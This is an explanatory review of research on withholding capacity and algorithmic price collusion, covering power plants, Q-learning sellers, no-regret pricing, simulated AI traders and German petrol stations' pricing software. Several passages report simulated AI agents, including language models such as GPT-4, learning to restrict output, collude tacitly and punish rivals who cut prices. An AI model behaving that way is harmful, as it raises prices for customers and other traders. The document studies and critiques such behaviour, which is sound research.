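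Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2019), in *Strategic Withholding through Production Failures*, observe that there were plenty of anecdotes about producers disguising such cuts as breakdowns, but little systematic evidence. They quote an intercepted conversation from June 2000 between traders at the American company Reliant, who had taken about 2,000 megawatts off the market. One says they shut down because prices were too low. That could be innocent, since a plant that cannot cover its variable cost should close. But the conversation also includes the remark that "we were gonna play some market power", which is hard to explain innocently.

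Fogelberg and Lazarczyk looked for systematic evidence in Sweden by testing whether reported failures depended on the price. Without withholding, failures should have technical causes, and the price should have no direct effect on them. But a failure also raises the price, so the two would move together even if every failure were real. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that isolates price changes the failures did not cause. They found that marginal producers, whose costs are close to the market price, based their decision to report a failure partly on price. Like the owner of the old truck, these producers lose least by stopping.

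Bergler and colleagues found something similar in Germany and Austria. Higher prices went with more unavailable marginal capacity for failures they classed as strategic, but not for other failures. Both studies find a pattern across many outages, but neither can show that a particular breakdown was false.

A power plant may not even have to stop generating to get a higher price. According to Ofgem (2025), the British energy regulator, some operators of gas and other thermal plants announced at short notice in the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23 that they would stop generating before the evening peak. Once such a plant shuts down, it must stay off for several hours, so it would have been unavailable later in the day, when the grid operator needed it. The grid operator therefore paid high prices to keep these plants running, even when supply was not truly scarce.

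### Learning agents in simulated power markets

Simulated generating companies also learned by trial and error to hold back capacity, and moved the price, in an earlier experiment reported in the review *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models (2022)*. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies (2020)* found that simulated prices rose by about 25% once a strategic bidder, or a group bidding together, controlled more than about 11% of capacity, and rose steeply once that share passed roughly 35%.

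Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, study batteries, which earn money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Every unit a battery trades narrows the price gap it profits from. They simulated 48 identical batteries and varied only the number of owners, from one to 48. They trained each owner's policy step by step to increase that owner's profit. With a single owner, the batteries charged and discharged more slowly than was best for society, which kept the price gap wide and increased the total fuel bill. This effect faded as the number of owners grew.

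The batteries followed the same logic as the trucks. But Brock and colleagues used training to calculate an equilibrium, and they do not claim that real trading software would learn this way. A separate calculation in *Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market (2025)* suggests that three competing storage operators are enough to bring prices close to the efficient level.

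Tacit collusion could undo that benefit of divided ownership. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) had four generators learn to bid in 18 versions of a small market. The agents raised their bids rather than switching plants off, but a bid too high to win has much the same effect as an idle plant. The researchers then picked three suspicious cases and forced one generator in each to pursue its short-term profit. In two cases, rivals cut their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later returned to high bids. In the third, no rival punished the deviator, and the high prices probably came from grid bottlenecks that shielded some plants from competition.

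The researchers then retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. The punishment disappeared in both cases, but bids did not consistently fall. Punishment was therefore only part of what kept prices up, and removing it might not have helped customers much. Because the researchers chose the most suspicious cases, the result does not show how often such collusion would arise.

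In *PowerMarketJax (2026)*, whose main test grid has 66 generators, learning agents raised prices by settling on bids of about 1.5 times their costs. They would have earned more in total if all had bid twice their costs. They didn't reach that level partly because each agent learned only from its own profit, so it couldn't learn what a joint increase would bring.

Language models have also restricted output in a generic market where firms choose how much to produce. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found that models such as GPT-4, which is now old, produced less in total than they would if each firm chose its best output given the others' output. Larger firms held back most, while small ones sometimes produced more than this benchmark. A small firm that does so is like the owner of one truck, who gains most when another driver stays home. When the researchers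 made the few largest firms always choose their most profitable output given recent market results, prices returned to the benchmark level.

There is little comparable evidence from transport. In *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained two competing robotaxi operators on data from real cities and found lower prices than under a monopoly.

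### Duties to offer, and how to defend an outage

The most direct remedy is a must-offer duty, which requires any available node to offer its capacity on the market. The duty does little unless the rules also cap the price. Otherwise, the owner of eight trucks could comply by offering the eighth at 500 a load, knowing that nobody would take it. Regulators can set the cap at the node's variable cost plus some allowance for wear and risk.

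Britain restricts what an operator may gain from withdrawing a plant. Under a licence condition that Ofgem (2023) brought into effect on 26 October 2023, a generator must not obtain an "excessive benefit". As Ofgem summarises it, the rule applies to inflexible plants that cut their planned output to zero during the day and then offer to run after all. The operator may still withdraw the plant, but it has less reason to do so to get a higher price. For ride-hailing, Wang and Fielbaum's review mentions bonuses and freeze periods as remedies for coordinated log-offs. Schröder and colleagues favour shared rides and better public transport, and doubt that capping the surge fee works. In their game, though, a lower maximum fee can help if customers do not leave. If the maximum falls from $5 to $2 in the example above, staying online becomes the better choice even with 1.8 customers.

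A must-offer duty covers only available capacity, so an owner can escape it by declaring a fault. Regulators therefore also need to check outages. They can compare outage dates with prices to decide whom to inspect, then examine the machine, its fault records and the repair bills.

An operator with a real outage can prepare for such a check. If a gearbox fails on a day when the price is 120, the best evidence is a sensor reading from before the price rose, ideally one that the operator's own software cannot edit. A workshop's report helps, as does a record of taking trucks off the road for the same fault on days when prices were low. The operator can also show what the outage did to its profit. An owner with only one truck clearly lost money, but an owner with eight has more to explain because it may have earned more on the other seven. If software declares the faults, the owner can keep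 market prices out of the software's inputs so that it cannot time a breakdown to suit the market.

These checks work less well when a healthy node waits. Brock and colleagues point out that a gas plant's costs follow from a publicly known fuel price, whereas the cost of using a battery now depends on what its energy could earn later. A regulator therefore has no clear test for whether the battery's owner is withholding. The same problem arises when a truck refuses a load at 100 because its software forecasts 130 tomorrow. The forecast may be honest, but the truck's fault log would be empty whether or not it was.

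## Q-learning sellers that reach high prices without communicating

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing software could arrive at high prices without anyone intending it. In their simulation, published in 2020, two programs that started with no knowledge of the market ended up with profits most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not send each other messages. Most later research on algorithmic collusion starts from this experiment, and researchers still disagree about why the prices were high.

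### The market

Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. The share of customers who choose seller 1 follows the logit formula, which economists often use to describe real markets:

share of seller 1 = e^((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. μ measures how different the products seem to customers. If μ is close to zero, almost everyone goes to the cheaper seller, as in the two-depot example. With a larger μ, the more expensive seller keeps some customers.

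In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit. A seller's profit is its share times (price − 1). The competitive price is then about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. The table applies the formula to these two prices and to two between them.

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's share | Seller 1's profit |
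|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 |
| 1.78 | 1.78 | 41% | 0.323 |
| 1.62 | 1.78 | 57% | 0.355 |
| 1.78 | 1.62 | 30% | 0.236 |

If both sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.62, its profit rises from 0.323 to 0.355 and its rival's falls to 0.236. Because each seller can gain by undercutting the other, high prices need some explanation.

The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program bases its choice only on the two prices from the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs and 15 possible choices for each, so everything a program learns fits in a table of 3,375 numbers.

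### How a Q-learning seller learns

Each number in the table is a Q-value. It estimates the total profit, now and in the future, from charging a particular price in a particular situation and choosing the best-rated prices afterwards. Future profit counts with a discount factor δ of 0.95. After every period the program corrects a single number, the one for the price it has just charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation)

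The learning rate α sets the weight of new experience. In the main experiment it is 0.15.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last period. Seller 1's table has a value of 6.46 for charging 1.78 again, which is what 0.323 per period is worth if it continues forever (0.323 ÷ 0.05). For a cut to 1.62, the table has 6.50. (The Q-values in this example are invented.) The program picks the higher number, cuts its price and earns 0.355. In the new situation, its own last price is 1.62 and its rival's is 1.78. Low prices have usually followed that situation in the past, so the best Q-value there is only 6.10. The program then calculates

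new Q = 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.10) ≈ 6.45

The value of cutting its price has dropped below 6.46, so next time the program will stay at 1.78. Its calculation treats the rival's price as just part of the situation and does not represent the rival's intentions.

A program that always picked the highest number would never retest prices it had written off early. In period *t*, each program therefore ignores its table with probability

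ε = e^(−βt)

and charges a random price instead. In the main experiment β is 0.000004. At first every price is random. After 100,000 periods 67% of choices still are, after 500,000 about 14%, and after a million fewer than 2%.

Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy under certain conditions when a single program learns in a stable environment. The proof does not apply to two sellers, because each one's environment includes another program that keeps changing its behaviour. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran simulations to test whether the programs would settle. They stopped a run once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods, and they repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Nearly all runs settled, taking about 400,000 periods when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

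### How high the prices went

The average profit gain in the main experiment was 0.85. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. (If both sellers charged 1.78, the profit gain would be 0.87.)

In 28% of runs, both sellers settled on the same constant price, and in 37% they settled on two different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually repeating every two periods.

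Adding sellers reduced collusion, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts, but only slowly. The profit gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Unequal costs also did little to help customers. The profit gain was still 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. A rival that entered and left the market at random disturbed collusion the most, but the profit gain fell only to somewhat under 0.60.

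Two further checks suggest that the programs had learned more than simply to charge high prices, and are consistent with the threat of punishment keeping prices up. The programs priced almost competitively when they had no memory of past prices, and also when they gave little weight to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 0.16, and most of that could come from rounding, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 prices they could choose from.

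### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues also tested directly for the punishment. They waited until a pair of programs had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and then let both act on what they had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In the same period as this response, the first seller also charged a low price, on average slightly above its rival's. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven periods.

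This response made the forced price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns an extra 0.032 in that period. In the next period, both prices are near 1.54 and that seller earns about 0.25, which is 0.073 less than before the cut. This loss is more than twice the earlier gain, and further losses follow until prices recover.

In about half of the runs, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's, at least in the situations that arose. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned genuine tacit collusion, supported by a reward-punishment scheme.

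### Would it happen outside a simulation?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel question the practical relevance of the experiment, and the length of training is one reason for doubt. At moderate settings the programs needed 850,000 periods on average. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, and more than 2,300 years for a depot that changed its fee once a day. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that a firm that explored by charging random prices for so long would go bankrupt in many industries, or at least replace its managers.

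Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue. They note that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms presumably train pricing software in simulation before using it. Such training is of limited use, however, because two programs that learn together learn to coordinate specifically with each other. When the researchers paired settled programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. That is still tens of thousands of periods, which means years for a shop that reprices every hour and possibly weeks for one that reprices every minute.

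More advanced algorithms may also learn to collude faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that one such class learned collusive prices much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes experiments with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. These programs colluded sooner but earned slightly lower profits. When a deep Q-learning seller competed with an ordinary one, it exploited the slower learner and the two did not collude. Real sellers are unlikely to use identical software, so the original experiment may overstate how easily they would coordinate.

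### Punishment or poor learning?

Prices can also stay high without any threat of punishment if the software never learns that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues suspected that this happened in an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profit restricted output even more than programs that could have punished each other.

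Abada and Lambin reached a similar conclusion about simulated operators of energy storage. According to the summary of this line of work in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), the programs did not retain enough information to make threats. They reached high prices when their ability to explore was limited and competitive prices when it was not. On this account, the high prices look like collusion but are a mistake that both sellers profit from.

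Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that prices depend heavily on how a program updates its table. The Q-learning seller described above updates only the number for the price it just charged. If a few low profits at 1.62 have left its estimate for that price too low, it will keep charging 1.78 and never correct the estimate. Asker and colleagues also tested programs that calculate after every period what each other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Such a program immediately calculates that 1.62 would have earned 0.355. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this change was enough to bring prices down to the competitive level among programs that maximize only current profit.

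Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that whether the collusion is genuine depends on how the programs explore. Their own programs try prices at random. Programs can also explore mechanically, for example if every Q-value starts out far too high. The Q-value of each price then falls when the program tries it, so the program moves on to the next. They accept that high prices reached in this way can be spurious, but maintain that random exploration produces genuine collusion.

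In one robustness check in the same researchers' 2020 experiment, programs with very high starting values and no random exploration appeared to collude almost perfectly. By the later standard, that collusion was probably spurious. The check shows how hard it is to distinguish genuine from spurious collusion using profits alone.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore examined the punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The rival retaliated in nearly every pair, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them, similar to the 2020 result. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. A cartel would welcome this, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price. Epivent and Lambin had found the same reaction earlier. In theory a collusive strategy may punish any change, including a price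 rise, but human cartels are not known to do this.

The recovery after the price war was also indiscriminate. With learning off, each combination of past prices leads to only one combination of new prices, so the researchers could trace where all 225 combinations led. In 914 pairs of programs, they all led to the same final prices or the same cycle. Those programs' prices would have recovered after any disturbance, so the recovery is no evidence that the programs detected a price cut and then stopped punishing it. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and his colleagues had already shown that strategies with no real reward-punishment scheme can produce the same fall and recovery.

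The most damaging result is that the average seller could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% by deviating from its learned strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated this gain from the best deviation of any kind, including plans that run over many periods and account for the other seller's reactions. The original test considered a seller that cuts its price once and then returns to its old strategy. In a smaller test with five pairs, trained until they settled as in the original experiment, the gain from the best deviation was 10.4%. Prices stayed high in these markets because the programs had stopped exploring before they found the profitable deviation.

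This account does not easily explain one observation by Calvano and colleagues. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. If the prices were only drifting back to their resting point, they should not move away from it first. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also accept that retaliation may deter simple price cuts. The programs seem to punish the most obvious kind of undercutting, but there is only weak evidence that this would stop a rival able to plan ahead.

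It is also unclear how much the high prices depend on the set-up. When sellers could choose among 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.70. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found prices only 24% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.37. They limited training to two million periods, which may explain part of the gap. Even with 200 prices to choose from, their sellers charged more than the competitive price. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes signs of algorithmic collusion in some real markets but describes the size of the threat as disputed.

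### High prices without any threat

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that regulators could not guarantee competitive prices by forbidding software that encodes threats, even if both sellers optimise well. Their argument uses regret, the difference between what a seller earned and what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever its rival does.

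No-swap-regret algorithms meet a stricter standard. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains that a seller using such an algorithm could not, in hindsight, have done better by replacing every use of any one price with another. Prices become competitive when both sellers use these algorithms, but high prices can arise when only one does.

Suppose two depots compete for one customer a day, who will pay up to €10 for a pallet space and always picks the cheaper depot. Suppose also that providing the space costs the depots nothing. Competition should then push the price down to almost nothing. Depot A sets its price with a no-regret algorithm, while Depot B ignores A and charges a random amount between €0 and €10 every day.

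If A charges €5, B charges more on half of the days, so A earns €2.50 a day on average. At €2, A gets the customer on 80% of days but averages only €1.60, and at €8 it gets the customer on 20% of days and again averages €1.60. A's algorithm therefore learns to charge about €5. B gets the customer whenever its price is lower, and averages €1.25 a day. Together they earn €3.75 a day, which is also the average price the customer pays. B cannot be threatening A, because nothing A does affects B's prices.

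B can earn more by choosing the odds of its random prices carefully. It wants A to charge as much as possible, since that leaves more room underneath. For some amount *k*, let the chance that B charges more than *p* be *k*/*p*, for every price *p* from *k* up to €10, and let B charge exactly €10 on the remaining days. At any price *p* in this range, A then earns

*p* × *k*/*p* = *k*

on average. All these prices are equally good for A, so a tiny change in B's odds is enough to make a price just below €10 the best. B now gets the customer on every day when it charges less than that, and earns an average of

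*k* × ln(10/*k*)

This is highest when *k* is 10/e, or about €3.68, and B then earns €3.68 a day as well. The customer pays €7.36 on average, or 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same percentage numerically for fine price grids. They proved only that the average price stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the grid.

A's algorithm charges nearly €10, so B could get the customer every day by charging €9.90, but if B did that for long, A's algorithm would learn to undercut it and prices would fall. If A uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, neither depot can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm. High prices can therefore be an equilibrium without either depot making threats or failing to optimise, which many economists had thought impossible.

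Jason Hartline, a computer scientist who has proposed allowing only no-swap-regret algorithms, told Quanta Magazine that this is not collusion, because collusion requires two parties and A has done nothing wrong. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that an audit for regret would catch B, which could have earned far more against the prices A actually charged. That seems right, but B's strategy requires no sophistication, and Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the proof, told the magazine that being "kind of dumb" has not been illegal in the past. Even if B set its prices purely at random, the customer would pay €3.75 on average.

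The proof covers two sellers and a fixed number of customers, and it assumes that A can work out what every other price would have earned. A therefore uses the same full updating that lowered prices in the work of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, so requiring it of only one seller would not be enough to protect customers.

### Traders that learn to hold back

In all of these models, sellers can see one another's past prices. Carriers with private contracts usually can't, and a seller who can't see rivals' prices can mistake weak demand for undercutting. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem, and *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies a similar one in a simulated financial market.

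In this market, a few traders get private information about an asset's value. Each can profit by buying when the asset is underpriced, but the more they buy, the faster the price rises to its true value and the less profit is left. As a group they would earn the most by trading cautiously, but each could gain by trading more. Truck owners face the same choice when they decide how many trucks to leave idle.

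The informed traders are Q-learning programs that cannot see each other's orders. They know only last period's price, last period's asset value, and the value of the new asset. The other participants make it harder for the informed traders to monitor one another. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news and buys when the price is low compared with the asset's long-term value. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price.

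Dou and colleagues found that the programs earned profits above the competitive level in a wide range of conditions, in two ways. One is a price trigger. If last period's price moved only moderately in response to news, the programs trade cautiously. If it moved a lot, someone probably traded aggressively, and all the programs then trade aggressively for a while, which reduces everyone's profit.

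The programs learn this pattern in stages. Early on, when rivals behave randomly, aggressive trading earns the most, so all the programs adopt it. Once they do, profits fall, and so do the Q-values for aggressive trading. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price movement. Cautious trading keeps price movements moderate, so these conditions recur. After a large movement, aggressive trading remains the best choice, and this acts as the punishment.

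Price triggers work only if the price is a good guide to what the other traders did. They arise when noise traders have little influence and many investors ignore news. In other conditions, the programs reach high profits because they give up on aggressive trading too easily, a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

Suppose an aggressive order earns 10 on average and a cautious one 9, and a program has estimated both correctly. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves out future profit.) On an unlucky day, random orders push the price the wrong way and the aggressive order loses 10. With a learning rate of 0.15, the program's estimate for aggressive orders drops to 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−10) = 7, so it switches to cautious orders. Once it has stopped exploring, it places no more aggressive orders, and the estimate stays too low. If the aggressive order instead earns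 30 on a lucky day, the estimate rises to 13. The program then keeps placing aggressive orders, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back towards 10. Further trading therefore corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. Because bad luck loses more money on a large order than on a small one, the programs drift towards caution.

Dou and colleagues describe the price trigger as collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the learning error as collusion through "artificial stupidity". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling either one collusion, since the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is stronger for the learning error, over-pruning, in which no trader responds to what another has done. Whether or not the behaviour is called collusion, it harms everyone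 else, because prices reflect the news less accurately and the extra profit comes at other traders' expense.

Noise affects the two mechanisms in opposite ways. It disables the price trigger, much as secret contracts hinder tacit collusion. But the programs in the simulated financial market kept earning high profits without the trigger, because noisy results led them to abandon aggressive trading by mistake. Whether private freight rates would have the same effect is an open question, but a depot that lowered its fee in a week when a storm kept ships away could wrongly learn that low fees are unprofitable and never try one again.

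## Petrol stations in Germany that adopted pricing software

The Q-learning sellers reached high prices only in simulations, but German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The researchers could not see which stations had adopted it, so they inferred this from the prices.

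### Why petrol suits the question

German stations must report every price change to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, so researchers can follow each station's price through the day. They can also tell fairly easily which stations compete, because petrol is much the same everywhere and few drivers go far out of their way to buy it. Because the wholesale price is also known, researchers can study the margin, the difference between what a station charges for a litre and the wholesale price. If crude oil becomes more expensive and the pump price rises by the same amount, the margin does not change.

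Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four researchers, point out in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that pricing software can also use the public data to train on rivals' past prices and to monitor their current ones perfectly. The German results are therefore a better guide to charging points or depots that post their fees than to carriers with private contracts.

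### Working out who had the software

Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how its price reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. Suppliers advertised their software as fast and responsive to market conditions, so a station that installed it should have changed in several of these ways at about the same time.

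Assad and colleagues searched for the most likely week of a change in each of the four measures at every station. An invented example shows a similar method. Suppose a station changed its price 4, 5, 4, 8, 9 and 8 times a day in six successive weeks. The average for the whole period is 6.3, and the squared differences from it add up to 25.3. Using separate averages for the first three weeks and the last three reduces the total to 1.3. Splitting the period after the second week reduces it only to 15.3, so the change most likely came after the third.

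The researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four changes came within four weeks of each other, because a single change might have another cause, such as a new manager who reprices more often. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. Suppliers' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available around then. The search could have picked other dates, so the match in timing is some evidence that it detected adoption of the software.

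### Separating the software from the stations that chose it

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. Suppose a new housing estate brings one station more customers. The owner might raise prices and also spend some of the extra money on software. A simple before-and-after comparison would then attribute the price increase to the software, even though the housing estate caused it.

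To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the method that Fogelberg and Lazarczyk applied to power plant failures. The variable had to make a station more likely to adopt the software without affecting its margin in any other way, so they chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. Brands have helped their stations pay for new technology before, such as electronic payment, and a brand's headquarters is unlikely to start such a programme because of one housing estate.

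Suppose 50% of Brand A's stations adopt the software and only 10% of Brand B's do, and that average margins then rise by 0.48 cents a litre more at Brand A. If the software is the only reason, the extra 40 percentage points of adopters must account for the whole difference. Each adopter therefore gained

0.48 ÷ 0.40 = 1.2 cents a litre

If the margin was initially 8 cents, that is a 15% increase. The calculation would be wrong if Brand A had also changed its pricing policy that summer, because it would count the new policy's effect as the software's.

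### Margins rose where every station adopted

According to Clark and Ershov, the estimated average increase in margins after stations adopted pricing software was about 15%, but the effect varied widely between markets. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins only at stations with rivals nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some of the stations adopted the software, but if all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

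The published study groups two-station and three-station markets together. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same colleagues reported on two-station markets separately and found the same pattern, with no change when one station adopted and a 28% increase when both did. They put the average effect of adoption at 9%. A notice from MSI (2024) for a talk by Ershov gives 30% for markets where all stations adopted. The pattern has been consistent, but the estimates vary too much to treat 40% as precise.

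At a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase in that margin would add about €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. This is only around 2% of the bill, but a large change in the station's earnings. For comparison, *The Effects of Competition in the Retail Gasoline Industry* found that when a new station opened in California, markups at existing stations nearby fell by 7%. Clark and Ershov note that the German increase is similar to those other researchers have found when petrol stations coordinate their prices.

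### Why it matters that both stations adopted

Margins did not rise at stations with no rivals, or at stations that were the only ones in their area to adopt the software. Better demand prediction does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have helped both kinds of station, and helped those with no rivals at least as much as those with a competitor nearby. Brand A's new pricing policy does not easily explain it either, because the policy should have raised margins whether or not the neighbouring station had software.

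Fast responses to price cuts would explain the pattern better. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, so each earns €8 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, sells 150 litres an hour and earns €10.50 an hour. If the other station's manager takes four hours to notice, the cut earns an extra €10. If software matches the cut within five minutes, it earns an extra 21 cents at most. Both stations then sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 7 cents and earn €1 an hour less than before, so the station that cut its price loses its extra 21 cents within another 13 minutes.

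When only one of two competing stations uses pricing software, the station without it has little reason to cut its price, because its rival will match the cut almost at once. But the station with software can still undercut its slower rival for hours at a time. Price cuts stop being profitable for both stations only when both can respond quickly.

The price data are consistent with this account. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but its response to a rival's price increases did not change. Clark and Ershov describe this as "somewhat analogous" to a punishment strategy or to price matching. Stations that are competing also match each other's cuts, so the faster response is evidence of softer competition only because margins rose too.

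### The delay before margins rose

Margins took about a year to start rising, according to the economics blog econlife (2020), which described an early draft of the study. Neither the abstract of the published paper nor Clark and Ershov's summary mentions the delay, so it deserves less weight than the difference between one adopter and two.

One would expect a delay if the programs had to learn that price cuts are unprofitable. Software that only predicted demand better, or only matched rivals' prices, should have had an effect within weeks. But the programs can't have learned from scratch, as the simulated sellers did. Even a station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only 7,300 changes in a year, far fewer than Calvano and colleagues' programs needed. Clark and Ershov explain that commercial programs first train on past data, which could shorten the learning period, though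 nobody outside the suppliers knows by how much.

People could also have caused the delay. Managers may have overruled the software at first and trusted it only later, or they may have noticed that their rivals now matched every cut. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, showed that human sellers can learn to coordinate too. They followed petrol prices in one city for 15 years and found that the dominant firms took three years to lead the market to higher margins, by experimenting with prices and setting examples that others could follow. A delay of a year is therefore evidence of learning, but the managers may have been learning rather than the software.

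### Doubts about the German result

The most basic objection to the study is that the researchers never observed the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) themselves write in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that it was "supposedly" introduced in 2017. The number of apparent adopters also depends on the details of the method. Their share was 30% of stations in the December 2020 draft and about 20% in the later version.

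Missing some adopters could make the effect look too large. If the search had found only half of the adopters in the example above, Brand A's adoption rate would appear to be 25% and Brand B's 5%. The same difference in margins would then imply a gain of 0.48 ÷ 0.20 = 2.4 cents per adopter, twice the true figure. The method could also wrongly count two neighbouring stations as adopters if they began to watch each other more closely for some other reason, since both would then reprice more often and respond faster.

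Even if the method identified the right stations, it could not show what their software did. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or they may have followed a simple matching rule that a person wrote. In theory, either could lead to high prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that simple programs that react to rivals' prices can raise prices even when sellers compete. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models two sellers that each choose a program and let it set prices for a while. In every equilibrium of that model, at least one seller earns close to the monopoly profit. If margins did take a year to rise, that is evidence against explanations in which the programs raise margins as soon as stations start using them.

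Neighbouring stations may also have bought their software from the same company. Harrington (2024) reports that software from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. Two copies of one program might coordinate more easily than two different programs, and a supplier that receives data from both stations could pass information between them. Clark and Ershov call for a census of the software stations use, because the right policy depends on whether rivals share a supplier. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

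The critical review *Algorithmic collusion* rated the 2020 version of the study as "weak positive" evidence that algorithmic collusion is plausible. That rating seems too low for the published finding that margins rose only where all stations adopted the software, which is hard to explain without some effect on competition. The rating is reasonable for the narrower claim that the programs learned to collude on their own.

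### Evidence from other countries

The closest thing to a replication comes from the Netherlands, where the competition authority found that, in contrast to the German result, pricing algorithms do not lead to clearly higher prices at the pump (Nieuws.nl, *ACM ziet weinig invloed van algoritmes op benzineprijzen*, 2026). More than half of Dutch stations use software that follows fixed rules, and fewer than 10% use software that optimises prices by itself.

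The Dutch finding is some evidence that simple pricing rules are not enough to raise prices, because those rules are common there. It is much weaker evidence about self-optimising software, because the German study found no increase in small markets until every station had adopted pricing software. If 10% of stations had self-optimising software and those stations were spread at random, both stations would have it in only one in 100 neighbouring pairs.

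In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), market prices were higher at first when participants could choose to let an algorithm set their prices, but fell in later rounds as participants overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. Fewer participants used it as time went on. German stations may have behaved differently, since Clark and Ershov report that, according to software suppliers, a large majority of adopters let the programs run without human intervention.

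Petrol margins can also be high for reasons that have no clear link to software. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Konkurransetilsynet* reports on a study in which Norway's competition authority examined the country's five largest petrol chains from 2024 to April 2026. The chains raise prices sharply on a few days each week, most stations within hours of one another, and prices then drift down. This looks like an Edgeworth cycle, but the authority found that it gives the chains higher average margins than stronger competition would. Until 2017 the increases came every Monday and Thursday, a pattern simple enough for people to follow without software. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), attributes high margins to "passive" pricing, in which stations follow local competitors instead of trying to win customers from them.

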